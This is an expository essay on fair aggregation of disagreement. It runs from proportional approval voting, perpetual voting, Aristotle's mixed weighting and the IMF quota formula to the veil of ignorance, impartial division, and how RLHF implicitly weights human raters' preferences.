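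The two rules give the same result for the 60 and the 40 but can give different results when voters share some but not all of their candidates. *Proportionality and the Limits of Welfarism* (Peters and Skowron, 2019) gives an example with six voters and 12 seats. Voters 1, 2 and 3 all approve the same three candidates, and each also approves one candidate whom no other voter approves. Voters 4, 5 and 6 each approve three candidates whom no other voter approves.

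| | Winners each approves under Phragmén's rule | Winners each approves under PAV |
|---|---|---|
| Voters 1, 2 and 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Voters 4, 5 and 6 | 2 | 3 |

Under Phragmén's rule, the first three voters, who make up half the electorate, fill half the seats with their three shared candidates and their three separate ones. Each of the other voters is a sixth of the electorate and fills a sixth of the seats. Under PAV, the first three voters fill only three seats and the others fill nine, but every voter approves of three winners.

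Peters and Skowron describe the result of Phragmén's rule as a fair distribution of power and the result of PAV as a fair distribution of welfare. Both committees receive 18 approvals in total. Someone who counts approved winners as benefits will prefer PAV, because moving a seat from voter 3's separate candidate to voter 4's third one makes those two voters more equal and affects nobody else. Someone who cares about influence will object that the first three voters had the voting weight to fill half the committee but filled only a quarter of it. The conflict goes beyond this example, since Peters and Skowron prove that no rule based only on how many winners each voter approves can always give groups the influence that Phragmén's rule gives them here.

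In 1899, Phragmén published his own objection to PAV, that it discourages agreements between parties, which he thought a very serious flaw. In a version of his example with five seats, 3,000 voters approve the four candidates of a large party, 1,000 approve the four of a small party, and all 4,000 approve one independent. Phragmén's rule elects the independent, three candidates from the large party and one from the small. PAV elects the independent and all four candidates of the large party, with 7,850 points against 7,750 for the other result, because it counts the independent as a benefit the small party's supporters already have. If those supporters pretended not to like the independent, PAV would give their party a seat.

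For a committee that will make decisions, equal influence seems the better aim. Two voters who each have three of the 12 representatives aren't necessarily equally well served, and people shouldn't lose seats because they agree with each other. PAV is easier to justify when the winners are things people use, such as library books, because a book that three readers enjoy helps all three.

### Taking turns over many decisions

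A minority of 40 people in a group of 100 would do better if decisions were shared out in proportion, like seats. Researchers call this perpetual voting. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) illustrates it with friends who choose an outing every week without knowing what anyone will want next month. If 60 people always want one kind of outing and 40 always want another, the 40 should get their choice two weeks in five.

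Phragmén's rule can do this by tracking a load for each person. Each decision creates a load of 1, which the people who approve of it share. The rule picks the option that keeps the highest resulting load as low as possible, so people who have won recently have to wait. The table shows the load each supporter would carry after a win.

| Decision | Load per person if the 60 win | Load per person if the 40 win | Winner |
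|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.017 | 0.025 | The 60 |
| 2 | 0.033 | 0.025 | The 40 |
| 3 | 0.033 | 0.050 | The 60 |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.050 | A tie |

Whoever loses the tie wins the fifth decision, so the totals are three and two.

Real groups change, and Chandak and colleagues study guarantees that don't require naming the groups beforehand. If 40 per cent of voters agree on all ten decisions, at least four should go their way. If they agree on only five of the ten, they are due two. Phragmén's rule meets this standard and needs no information about future decisions. But under this standard, a decision counts as a success for the group if *any* member approves the result. Suppose two people make up half the electorate and both approve option A in each of eight rounds, while one also likes B and the other C. Choosing B twice and C twice would count as four successes for the pair, although each person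 got only two. A stricter version requires at least one member of the group to approve four of the results. PAV satisfies it, but requires knowing everyone's preferences on every decision in advance.

*Perpetual Voting* (Lackner and Maly, 2021) also considers upper limits. Forty per cent of seven decisions is 2.8, so the minority would be entitled to at least two and at most three. Each of Chandak and colleagues' three main rules can give a group more than its upper limit.

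They tested their rules on anonymised ballots from elections in California and Colorado in 2020 and 2022, where people vote on many offices and proposals on the same ballot. In Shasta County, California, a typical district had 32 issues and about 1,700 voters. PAV spread approved results more equally across voters than the usual method of choosing the most popular option on each issue, and it hardly lowered the average number of approved results per voter. This suggests that minorities could get more of what they want with little loss to everyone else, though the voters filled in those ballots under the ordinary rules and might have voted differently under PAV.

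Chandak and colleagues also used a large survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. They trained a separate model to predict the choices of respondents from each of 197 countries, then had the models vote on 100 dilemmas picked to cause disagreement. A single model trained on equal numbers of answers from every country chose the most popular option 84 per cent of the time. Equal shares of the training data did not give the countries proportional shares of the decisions, whereas the proportional rules satisfied the countries much more equally.

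### Gaming the accounts

Once a rule records people's wins, they have a reason to hide them. Suppose all 100 people like the first proposal. If everyone says so, they share its load, and the 60 win the next contested decision. If the 40 pretend to dislike the proposal, it still passes, but the 60 carry the whole load and the 40 win the next decision. Chandak and colleagues explain that no proportional rule of this kind can stop people from gaining by lying. A random ballot can, but it leaves each decision to luck.

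The order of decisions matters too. A chair who wants the 60 to win an important vote can schedule it just after the 40 have won a trivial one. Winning two decisions in five is also worth little to the 40 if they choose the stationery and the office plants while the 60 choose the budget, the director and the rent. Chandak and colleagues suggest weighting issues by importance. But an issue may matter much more to one group than to another, and asking people how much each issue matters to them would encourage them to exaggerate, which is also a problem for stake-weighted majority voting.

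The standard model also assumes that the same people vote every time. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) deals with the unfairness that can arise when some of them are absent. Finding the best set of decisions under PAV can also take far too long, so Chandak and colleagues left out districts with more than 10,000 voters. A faster version gives the same guarantees. It starts with any set of decisions and keeps changing one at a time as long as the score rises enough.

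### Decisions people can't share

Taking turns doesn't work for some decisions. A country can't alternate between driving on the left and driving on the right, and it can usually leave a union of states only once. Letting one randomly drawn ballot decide would give the minority a chance of winning equal to its share of the vote, but most people would strongly object to settling such questions that way.

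Sometimes the losers can get something else in return. Parties forming a coalition often negotiate one programme covering dozens of issues, and a party that concedes on a tax can get its way on schools. This works badly when one issue matters more to people than all the others put together. People whose village is about to be flooded for a reservoir won't accept getting their way on the next four planning decisions as their share.

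Some decisions shouldn't be shared out in proportion to numbers. Suppose 10 per cent of a town's voters want to drive out a religious minority, and they approve only that option in each of ten decisions. Majority rule would defeat them every time, but any method that meets Chandak and colleagues' guarantee has to let them win once. A random ballot is even more dangerous, because if one voter in a hundred wants the persecution, a hundred draws have a 63 per cent chance of producing it at least once.

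Majority rule wouldn't protect people from being driven out if 60 per cent of voters wanted it, so this danger isn't a reason to go back to majority rule. The town has to remove such options before anyone votes, by giving people rights that no share of the votes can override. This needs some care, because whoever writes the list of options could remove ones they merely dislike. But once driving people out is off the list, the town can let its minorities have their turn on bus routes and festivals without endangering anyone.

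## Deciding when the parties dispute the criterion

A town that lets its minorities take turns has already decided that every resident counts equally. If some residents dispute this, the town could vote on it, but it would first have to decide how much each person's vote should count.

Suppose a city has ten rich citizens and twenty poor ones, the numbers Aristotle uses in the *Politics*, and each rich citizen owns three times as much as each poor one. They must choose between one vote per person and votes in proportion to property. If everyone votes for the rule that gives them more power, one vote per person wins 20 to 10 when each person has one vote, but votes in proportion to property win 30 to 20 when votes are weighted by property. A vote on which rule to use for that choice would split the same way, and so would any vote after it.

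The economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson call a voting rule self-stable if no rival rule could replace it in a vote held under the rule itself. Self-stability is useful in a constitution, but it isn't evidence of fairness, because a rule that gives a king all the votes is also self-stable if he votes to keep them.

Weights make no difference if a decision requires unanimity, but some default must apply until everyone agrees, and whoever likes that default has no reason to accept anything else. The parties therefore need a starting point that they haven't voted on. They also need some protection against the common tendency of people to think the fairest standard is the one that gives them more.

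### Mixing heads and property

Aristotle rejects deciding by property alone, because a man who owned more than all the other rich men together could then rule alone, which would be tyranny. He also rejects deciding by numbers alone, because the poor majority could then confiscate the property of the rich. He proposes that a measure should stand if most of the rich and most of the poor support it. If the classes disagree, the citizens add up the property of the people on each side, and the side with the larger total wins.

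In Aristotle's example, six of the rich and five of the poor vote one way, while four of the rich and fifteen of the poor vote the other. He doesn't say how much anyone owns. *Aristotle's Social Choice* (Tangian 2026) reprints a footnote by the translator Harris Rackham, who supposes that the rich are twice as wealthy on average. Each rich citizen then has two votes, and the first side loses 17 to 23, though other weights give other results.

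| Votes per rich citizen | 6 rich and 5 poor | 4 rich and 15 poor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 19 |
| 2 | 17 | 23 |
| 5 | 35 | 35 |
| 6 | 41 | 39 |
| Only the rich vote | 6 | 4 |

Giving each rich person two votes is a special case because it gives each class 20 votes. The more united class then always wins, and here 75 per cent of the poor voted together but only 60 per cent of the rich. That seems a reasonable way to treat two groups who can't agree on whether to count people or property. But the weighting depends on where someone draws the line between the classes. If a lower line put five of the poor in the richer class, each class would have 15 members, and equal totals would mean one vote per person.

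Tangian turns Aristotle's scattered remarks on mixed government into a general formula:

weight of citizen i = C + mᵢ

Here C is the same for everyone and mᵢ is the citizen's wealth. The constant is Tangian's reconstruction, since Aristotle's own example adds up only property. Suppose each rich citizen owns 8 minae, each poor citizen owns 1, and C is 1. The weights are 9 and 2, and the side with most of the poor wins by 66 to 64. A mina was worth 100 drachmas. If the same property is recorded in drachmas and C stays at 1, the weights become 801 and 101, and the other side wins by 5,311 to 4,719, though nobody's wealth or vote has changed. As Tangian notes, the unit and the constant set the balance between democracy and oligarchy, so whoever chooses them settles most of the dispute between the rich and the poor.

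### The IMF's quota formula

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that can't pay their foreign bills, distributes votes in much the same way. Each of its 191 members has the same number of basic votes, plus votes in proportion to its quota. Basic votes make up about 5.5 per cent of the total, so the argument is almost entirely about quotas.

Members agreed on the current formula in 2008. G20 Brazil's *IMF Quota Share Realignment* (2024) gives it as follows, with every variable measured as a country's share of the world total:

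quota share = (0.5 × GDP + 0.3 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

The exponent narrows the gaps between countries. If the expression in brackets is 16 times as large for one country as for another, the first country's share is only about 13.9 times as large. Each component has critics.

| Component | What it measures | The dispute |
|---|---|---|
| GDP, 50% | 60% output at market exchange rates, 40% output adjusted for local prices | Many developing countries say market rates understate their economies |
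| Openness, 30% | Payments to and from the rest of the world | Gross flows may count the same value twice, and trade inside a currency union may not belong |
| Variability, 15% | How much a country's foreign receipts and capital flows fluctuate | It was meant to indicate potential need for loans, and does so badly |
| Reserves, 5% | Holdings of foreign currency, gold and similar assets | Little, since most members accept the 5% |

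The formula mixes several criteria that philosophers keep apart. GDP and reserves indicate what a country can contribute, openness roughly indicates its stake in the world economy, and variability was supposed to represent need. An IMF review in 2013 concluded that variability was a poor guide to need and mostly repeated what openness already measured. Dropping it had considerable support, but members couldn't agree which component should receive its 15 per cent weight.

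Two imaginary countries show the effect of moving variability's 15 per cent weight to GDP or to openness. The large one has 10 per cent of the world's GDP and reserves but 5 per cent of its openness and variability. The small one has 1 per cent and 3 per cent respectively. Before the exponent is applied, they score 7.75 and 1.9 under the existing weights. Moving the 15 per cent to GDP changes the scores to 8.5 and 1.6. Moving it to openness leaves them unchanged, because each country's shares of openness and variability are the same. Real shares don't match exactly, but the example helps explain why some members accepted the move to openness and others said it would defeat the purpose of the reform.

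Countries also propose new components, usually ones that would help them. T20 Brasil's *Reimagining the IMF* argues for larger African quotas because of financial need and vulnerability to shocks. Some members want credit for voluntary contributions. The finance ministers of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, China and India, rejected that idea in September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *BRICS finance ministers, central bank chiefs flag concerns on unilateral tariffs* (2026). Other members and civil society groups have suggested adding population, but the proposal has never had enough support for the IMF's staff to study it.

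Part of the trouble is that a single quota determines what a country pays in, helps determine how much it can borrow, and supplies most of its votes. Wealth is a good reason to ask a country for more money, and need is a good reason to lend it more, but the IMF uses one number for both. Separate numbers would let the IMF distribute each good by the criterion that suits it, as Aristotle suggested for the benefactor and the needy friend. Creditor countries would probably object that they'd be paying for loans they no longer controlled, so the dispute over votes would remain.

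The regress also occurs at the IMF. A change in quotas needs 85 per cent of the existing voting power, and the United States alone holds more than 15 per cent. According to G20 Brazil, any reform must in practice win over members whose shares are already too large. In 2023 the members instead approved a 50 per cent increase in every quota, which would leave all the shares unchanged. Shalal reported for Reuters that governors with nearly 93 per cent of the votes supported the increase and asked for ideas about a new formula by June 2025. The increase still hadn't taken effect in May 2026, when the Fund gave members another six months to consent to it, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026).

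In its April 2026 list of principles, the IMF (2026) acknowledges that members disagree about whether the 2008 quota formula still meets its own standards, one of which is that the results should be broadly acceptable to the membership. The formula also has limited force, because members can depart from it whenever they agree on something else. The Boston University Global Development Policy Center (2025) judged that applying it looked politically unfeasible.

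Mixing criteria narrows a disagreement. Members who once argued about what entitles a country to power now argue about 15 percentage points, and they can calculate how much of their share they would lose under each proposal. This is also a weakness, because a government that knows the result of every formula can start from the share it wants and then choose a principle that produces it.

### Choosing without knowing who you are

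A government that didn't know which country it represented couldn't choose a criterion by working backwards from the result it wanted. Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* builds on this idea. It imagines people choosing principles for their society behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides their class, talents, sex and even their ideas about what makes a life good, so that nobody can favour a principle because it benefits them more.

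Rawls thought they would choose by maximin, the rule that always protected Clara, while Harsanyi, who had used a similar device in the 1950s, thought they would maximise average well-being. Their disagreement affects Ada and Ben. Ada needs twice as much money as Ben. If this means she needs twice as much to reach the same standard of living, then 1,000 buys her half a unit when it buys Ben one.

| Criterion | Ada's standard of living | Ben's standard of living | Lowest | Average |
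|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 2 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Need | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Equal shares | 3 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |

Rawls's rule of protecting the lowest position selects need as the criterion. Harsanyi's rule selects contribution, because Ben benefits more from the same amount of money. Rawls meant his principle for a society's basic institutions, not for two partners, but the arithmetic of each rule is the same in both settings. So Ada and Ben could both be impartial and still disagree about how to divide the 12,000.

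The main dispute is over Harsanyi's assumption of equal chances. Rawls denied that people behind the veil had any basis for assigning chances. He added that people choosing once for their whole lives would refuse to risk an intolerable outcome when they could secure a decent one. Harsanyi answered with a choice between a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago. Anyone who always guarded against the worst outcome would have to refuse the better job, because the flight to Chicago might crash.

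Harsanyi's flight example refutes extreme caution as a general rule for making decisions, but it doesn't show that people should ignore how bad the lowest position is. People board planes because a crash is very unlikely, whereas a person who might turn out to be either Ada or Ben has a one in two chance of being Ada.

The veil also favours some criteria over others. Nozick pointed out that people who don't know who made or traded what can't choose a principle on which those facts matter, so the veil excludes his theory from the start. A designer could reveal those facts, but would then need a reason to hide facts about talent. An equal chance of being anyone also gives every person the same weight, but if the designer leaves Ada's children off the list of people one might turn out to be, their interests don't count. The veil keeps self-interest out of the choice, but it can't be used to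 decide who has standing, because its designer has to decide that first.

### Testing the veil on real people

Laura Weidinger and colleagues tested the veil in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice* (2023). They ran five studies with 2,508 participants and preregistered two of them. Each participant belonged to a group of four whose members gathered wood in separate fields, some full of trees and others sparse. Participants chose between two principles for an AI assistant that could help the group. Under one, it would work mostly in the dense fields, where it could add most to the group's total. Under the other, it would help the members with the sparse fields.

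Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, and others chose behind the veil, without knowing. Those behind the veil were more likely to choose the principle that helped the worst-off. They also mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choices, without being prompted. The researchers then revealed everyone's positions and let people choose again. Participants who had first chosen behind the veil were more likely to keep their choice, even when switching would have paid them more.

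This isn't what Harsanyi's argument predicts for people who care only about their own expected payment, since helping in the dense fields produced more wood overall. The researchers found that neither attitudes to risk nor political views adequately explained the choices. The veil seems to have made people think about fairness as well as their odds.

The design of the AI studies limits what we can conclude about other disputes. Participants had only two principles to choose from. In experiments that Norman Frohlich, Joe Oppenheimer and Cheryl Eavey published in 1987, groups who didn't know what income they would get could also choose to maximise average income while guaranteeing a minimum. Most groups chose that, and hardly any chose to put the worst-off first. Participants in the AI studies also got their fields by luck. Almås and colleagues found in 60 countries that people accept much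 more inequality when it comes from performance, so a group whose members had cleared their own fields might have chosen differently.

The evidence that people stick to their first choices is more useful for those who have to live with a decision. An agreement made behind a veil is of little use if everyone abandons it once they learn what they lose by it. But these participants stood to lose only a small payment, and nobody has shown that the effect would hold in a vote on pensions or on a country's IMF quota. Ada and Ben also can't forget who they are. They can only try to imagine not knowing, and each will know which answer they hope to reach.

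### Judging everyone except yourself

Another way to remove self-interest is to keep people from judging their own shares. In *Impartial Division of a Dollar* (2008), Geoffroy de Clippel, Hervé Moulin and Nicolaus Tideman study methods in which each person reports only how the others' shares should compare, and nobody's report affects their own share. If all the reports fit a single division, the method must choose that division.

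Suppose Ada, Ben and Clara take on a fourth partner, Dev. Ada says Ben, Clara and Dev should get money in the ratio 2:3:6. Ben says the ratio for Ada, Clara and Dev should be 1:3:6, and the other two give ratios consistent with these. Of the 12,000, Ada gets 1,000, Ben 2,000, Clara 3,000 and Dev 6,000. The partners don't have to agree on a criterion as long as their ratios are consistent, so Ada might be thinking about hours and Ben about customers.

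With three partners there is a snag. Suppose Ada thinks Clara should get twice as much as Ben, Ben thinks Ada and Clara should get the same, and Clara thinks Ada and Ben should get the same. Each person's share can be worked out from the other two reports:

- Ada counts as one part. Clara's report puts Ben at one part too, and Ben's puts Clara at one. Ada gets a third, or 4,000.
- Ben counts as one part. Clara's report puts Ada at one part, and Ada's puts Clara at two. Ben gets a quarter, or 3,000.
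- Clara counts as one part. Ben's report puts Ada at one part, and Ada's puts Ben at half. Clara gets 1 part in 2.5, or 4,800.

That comes to 11,800 and leaves 200. The shares never exceed the total, but they fall short whenever the reports conflict. If Ada kept the leftover money, she could raise it from 200 to about 1,286 by claiming that Clara deserved ten times as much as Ben. De Clippel, Moulin and Tideman prove that no method for three people can avoid this kind of problem and still pay out everything.

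Four people are enough for this method. The partners can calculate the shares of Ada, Ben and Clara without using Dev's report and give Dev the remainder, so he can't influence it. They then repeat this with each of the others in Dev's position and average the four results.

The method stops people from favouring themselves directly, but not from favouring each other. In the three-person version, suppose an honest division would be 4,000 each. If Ada and Ben secretly agree to say that the other deserves ten times as much as Clara, and Clara honestly rates the two of them as equals, Ada and Ben get about 5,714 each and Clara gets about 571. People can also favour each other without conspiring. If the ten rich citizens sincerely think that wealth deserves power and the twenty poor ones don't, each citizen can help their own class without affecting their own share.

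Larger groups also have several opinions about each pair of people, and someone has to combine them. Averaging with equal weights would give the poor about two thirds of the influence over the result. Weighting the judges by their property would give the rich more influence. For a team of colleagues with no factions, equal weights are probably uncontroversial, and the method suits bonuses or credit for joint work very well. It helps much less in a society whose factions caused the dispute. It's useless for Ada and Ben alone, since neither has two other people to compare.

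### Bargaining and drawing lots

Ada and Ben could bargain. They would have to agree only on an amount, even if they still disagreed about what is fair. Once they signed, nobody would need to weigh their preferences.

But bargaining rewards patience. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed a model in which two people take turns making offers until one accepts. Suppose each exchange takes a month. Ada's rent is due, so a pound in a month's time is worth only 80p to her now, while to Ben it's worth 95p. If Ben makes the first offer, the model predicts that he will get 10,000 and Ada 2,000. If she goes first, she gets 2,500.

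Ada would get 4,000 under contribution, the criterion least favourable to her. Her need is the best argument for giving her more, but in bargaining it makes her accept less. Bargaining settles the dispute about weights by giving more weight to whoever can wait longer. Aristotle made a related complaint after his example of the ten and the twenty. He thought it hard to discover what is equal and just, but harder to persuade people not to take advantage of others when they can, because the strong ignore both equality and justice.

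An arbitrator could make the bargaining fairer by paying Ada's rent while she and Ben negotiate. That would remove much of Ben's advantage. But to decide how much to help Ada, the arbitrator would need a view about what bargaining position each of them ought to have, which is close to the question Ada and Ben started with.

Drawing lots doesn't depend on patience. If the partners pick contribution, need or equality at random, Ada has an equal chance of getting 4,000, 8,000 or 6,000. She would get 6,000 on average, the same as under the equal split, so a cautious person would prefer the equal split. A draw makes more sense for something they can't divide, such as the only office with a window.

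The list of criteria is easy to manipulate. Ben could say that contribution is two criteria, the money he invested and the customers he brought in, and ask for a slip for each. If each would give him 8,000, Ada's average falls to 5,500. It's safer to draw a person and let that person choose the criterion, because splitting a criterion wouldn't raise Ben's chance of being drawn.

For the thirty citizens, though, drawing a person to decide raises the question of weights again. If every citizen has an equal chance, a rich citizen gets to choose one time in three. If chances are proportional to wealth, and the rich are on average twice as wealthy as the poor, a rich citizen gets to choose half the time. A lottery treats every ticket equally, but someone has to decide how many tickets each citizen gets. Aristotle used lots only to break exact ties, where both sides have already accepted the weights.

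### Is an equal split neutral?

Many people think equality is the default when nobody can justify anything else. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin gave the example of dividing a cake among ten people. If he gives each of them a tenth, nobody asks him why, but if he gives someone more, he has to provide a reason. The parties in these disputes reject each other's reasons, so equal shares seem to follow.

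Equal shares of a cake look neutral because everyone agrees that the ten people are the right units. In other cases, the units are part of the dispute. The IMF could give equal votes to every country, every person or every dollar of output, and each would be equal by its own measure. The increase that members approved in 2023 is also equal in proportional terms, since every quota would grow by 50 per cent. A country with a quota of 100 would gain 50, and one with a quota of 2 would gain 1. Many of the poorer members saw this as a failure to correct an unfair distribution.

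Even when the parties agree on the units, equal shares are proportional shares under the democrats' criterion, as Tangian also notes, so an oligarch who accepts an equal split as the default has already given up his own criterion. Berlin's presumption requires people to treat like cases alike until someone shows a difference, and the oligarch thinks he has shown one.

A more modest argument for equal shares is that they limit how badly the partners can go wrong. Suppose either need or contribution is the right criterion for Ada and Ben, but nobody knows which. If they divide the money by contribution but need is right, Ada is short by 4,000. If they split it equally, neither is short by more than 2,000, whichever criterion is right. This is a good reason to split the money equally when the leading criteria favor different partners. But if Ada had also contributed three times as much as Ben,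 she would be due 8,000 by need and 9,000 by contribution, so giving her 6,000 would be wrong on both criteria.

Equal shares are also harder to manipulate than most alternatives, because nobody gains by exaggerating their needs or hours. However, a rule that keeps shares equal until everyone agrees otherwise gives people a reason to disagree. If Ada privately accepts that contribution is the right criterion, she can get 6,000 instead of 4,000 by pretending not to. The more firmly everyone expects the default to apply, the less reason anyone has to admit that the other side's argument has merit.

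Equality has a stronger case as a way of choosing the criterion than as the criterion itself. Thomas Christiano argues that when people disagree about justice, giving them an equal say treats them as equals in a way everyone can see, whereas any other arrangement requires some of them to trust a judgement they reject. An equal say in choosing the criterion doesn't require equal shares afterwards. The thirty citizens could each have one vote and then decide to pay the sick more than the healthy, or the skilled more than the unskilled.

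An equal first vote isn't neutral either, and people who believe in rule by the wise or the wealthy will say so. It stops the regress only because everyone who accepts it agrees not to ask for weights on that vote. But the alternatives also have to stop somewhere, and most stop at a judgement about who counts for more, made by people who expect to count for more themselves, whereas an equal first vote doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of their own merits.

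With one vote each, the twenty poor citizens can choose a criterion that takes everything the ten rich citizens own, which is the danger Aristotle saw in deciding by number alone. To prevent this, the citizens would need to protect some property before the first vote, and they would probably disagree about how much. Ada and Ben have a simpler problem, which is that with one vote each they would tie.

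## Whose preferences count for more in AI trained on human feedback

Ada and Ben know that they disagree about how much each of them should count. The people whose judgements are used to train AI systems have the same kind of disagreement, but a company can build a system without ever discussing it. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, argue that the standard training method largely avoids the question of how much each person should count. The method still weights people, because each step affects how much a person's judgements change the finished system.

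### How the training works

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a language model that can already write fluent text.

1. The developer recruits people, called raters, and shows them questions with two or more answers from the model.
2. Each rater says which answer is better.
3. The developer pools these comparisons and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives every answer a score.
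4. The developer adjusts the language model until its answers earn high scores.

The reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two scores into a probability:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = exp(score of A) / (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B))

Training finds the scores that make the recorded comparisons most likely. Each answer has only one score, so the scores can't show that one group of raters loved an answer and another group hated it. Some developers instead use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, using the same formula.

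### Who supplies the comparisons

Developers first weight people's preferences when they recruit raters. Someone who will use the system for years is a stakeholder, but if the developer recruits neither her nor anyone like her, her preferences have a weight of zero. If half of a country's adults are over 45 but only 20 of 100 raters are, each older adult has a quarter of the influence of each younger one.

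A rater's weight also depends on how many comparisons she supplies. Once the developer has pooled the comparisons, each one counts the same, so a rater who supplied 300 has thirty times the weight of a rater who supplied 10. The way a rater scores answers can also affect how many comparisons she supplies. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) uses PRISM, a public dataset in which raters give each answer a numerical score, and turns every pair of answers with different scores into a comparison. A rater who gives four answers four different scores supplies six comparisons. A rater who scores one answer highest and the other three equally supplies three, and so gets half the weight.

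A comparison also doesn't record how much the rater cares. One person may reject an answer because it would endanger her, and another because he finds it slightly too chatty, but each supplies one comparison. Strength of preference shows up only indirectly, when nearly indifferent people choose less consistently and their answers partly cancel out.

### From 60 per cent to every answer

Suppose 100 raters each compare answers A and B to the same question, and 60 prefer A. The Bradley–Terry formula then scores A higher than B by log(60/40), or about 0.41. A language model that maximises its average score always gives A, because any chance of giving B would lower the average. The 40 raters who prefer B have 40 per cent of the weight in setting the scores but no share of the outcomes, like a permanent minority under majority rule.

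Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that the model always gives the answer the majority prefers, however small the majority is. If 51 raters prefer A, the model always gives A, and if two of them switch to B, it always gives B.

In practice, developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The best the model can then do is to give each answer with a probability proportional to

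original probability × exp(score / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. If the original model gave A and B equally often, the 60–40 split leads to these results.

| Strength of the penalty, β | How often the model gives A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 98% |
| No penalty | 100% |

Sana and colleagues use a β of 0.1 in their own training. At that value, the minority gets its preferred answer less than 2 per cent of the time. A setting that looks purely technical therefore strongly affects how much the minority's preferences count.

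The table also explains why two findings seem to conflict. Kim and colleagues find that the system always gives the majority's answer. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled RLHF affects each person's welfare, on average, exactly as if the system answered every question by following a randomly chosen rater, which would give A only 60 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues assume that the language model maximises its score, whereas Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that it gives each answer as often as the fitted formula predicts people would choose it, as in the first row of the table. Wojtowicz and colleagues also assume that people later ask the same mix of questions as the raters saw. Training with a β of 0.1 produces a result much closer to always giving the majority's answer.

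The result can reverse if some raters supply more comparisons than others. If each of the 40 had supplied three comparisons and each of the 60 only one, B would have won 120 of the 180 comparisons. Without a penalty, the model would always give B, the answer most raters liked less.

### Why a third answer can change the winner

With more than two answers, RLHF no longer reliably follows the majority. It behaves like the Borda count, a voting method in which each person gives no points to their last choice, one point to the choice above it, and so on. Suppose the raters rank three answers as follows.

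| | 60 raters | 40 raters | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First (2 points each) | Last (0) | 120 |
| B | Second (1) | First (2) | 140 |
| C | Last (0) | Second (1) | 40 |

B wins, although 60 of the 100 raters like A best. If the raters compare every pair of answers equally often, RLHF favours B too, because the Bradley–Terry scores then rank the answers by the share of their comparisons they win. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with each rival. B wins only 40 per cent against A but all of them against C, an average of 70 per cent. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell established this link with the Borda count in work from 2023 and 2024, and Kim and colleagues include a proof of it.

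C is nobody's favourite, yet adding it changes the winner from A to B. This breaks Arrow's condition that the ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. So the developer also affects the result, probably without meaning to, by choosing which answers to show the raters.

Raters can also exploit this. Suppose the 40 really prefer A to C. If they report that honestly, A gets 160 points and wins. If they instead pretend A is their last choice, they produce the table above and B wins.

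A newer method, Nash learning from human feedback, avoids this problem by looking for a way of answering that no other way would beat in a majority of comparisons. In the example it always gives A, so the 40 again get nothing.

### Giving answers in proportion to their support

Kim and colleagues want a model to give each answer in rough proportion to the share of people who like it best, which is close to drawing a random ballot. But those shares can't be worked out from pairwise comparisons. Suppose half of the raters rank the answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every comparison is then a tie. Every comparison would also be a tie if all six possible rankings were equally common, but B would then be the favourite of a third of the raters instead of none.

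The comparisons still limit how many raters can have a given answer as their favourite. If only 40 per cent of raters prefer B to A, then B can't be the favourite of more than 40 per cent. Kim and colleagues calculate each answer's limit from its worst result against any rival, then give the answers in proportion to their limits. In the Borda example, the limits are 60 per cent for A, 40 for B and zero for C, which match the true shares exactly. When every comparison is a tie, each answer has a limit of 50 per cent, so each gets a third. But if the ties come from two equal, opposed camps, each camp's favourite is due half, and the remaining third goes to an answer that everyone ranks second.

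They tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and averaged the results of 50 runs. The first measure is how often people preferred the recommended film to a random one. The second is the lowest ratio, across all the films, of a film's share of the recommendations to the share of people who like that film best. A score of 1 would mean that every group of people with the same favorite film got at least its full share.

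| Method | Preferred to a random film | Lowest share relative to support |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| Nash learning | 77.1% | 0 |
| Proportional method | 59.9% | 0.49 |

The proportional method gave every group at least about half of its proportional share, but its choices were much less popular overall. Developers can adjust a setting to balance proportionality against popularity. A group that misreported its preferences could raise its favourite film's chances by 6.1 percentage points on average under RLHF, but by less than 0.1 points under a version of the proportional method that leaned slightly towards popular films.

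The results for language models are weaker. Kim and colleagues trained a small model to name a favourite colour, using 1,000 simulated raters. The lowest relative share was 0.09, compared with zero under DPO. On a dataset about writing style, where another language model stood in for the raters, the lowest share was 0.50, compared with 0.38 under DPO, with almost no loss of popularity. On a dataset about readers' expertise, the two methods hardly differed. Kim and colleagues call these results initial evidence that the method can work at scale.

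Answering in proportion to raters' preferences makes sense for questions about colours and films, but much less for medical ones. If 40 per cent of raters prefer an answer with the wrong dose, the model shouldn't give that answer 40 per cent of the time. Like any random ballot, the method also gives a share to people who prefer cruel answers. The developer therefore has to decide first which questions are matters of taste, because the raters' comparisons don't contain that information.

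### Training on a representative panel

Sana and colleagues correct for the unequal weights that result from who was recruited and how much work each rater did. They use a method designed for choosing citizens' assemblies by lot to draw a panel of 145 from 1,394 PRISM raters. The panel roughly matches US adults in age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. Within those limits, the lottery gives the rater least likely to be selected as high a chance as possible.

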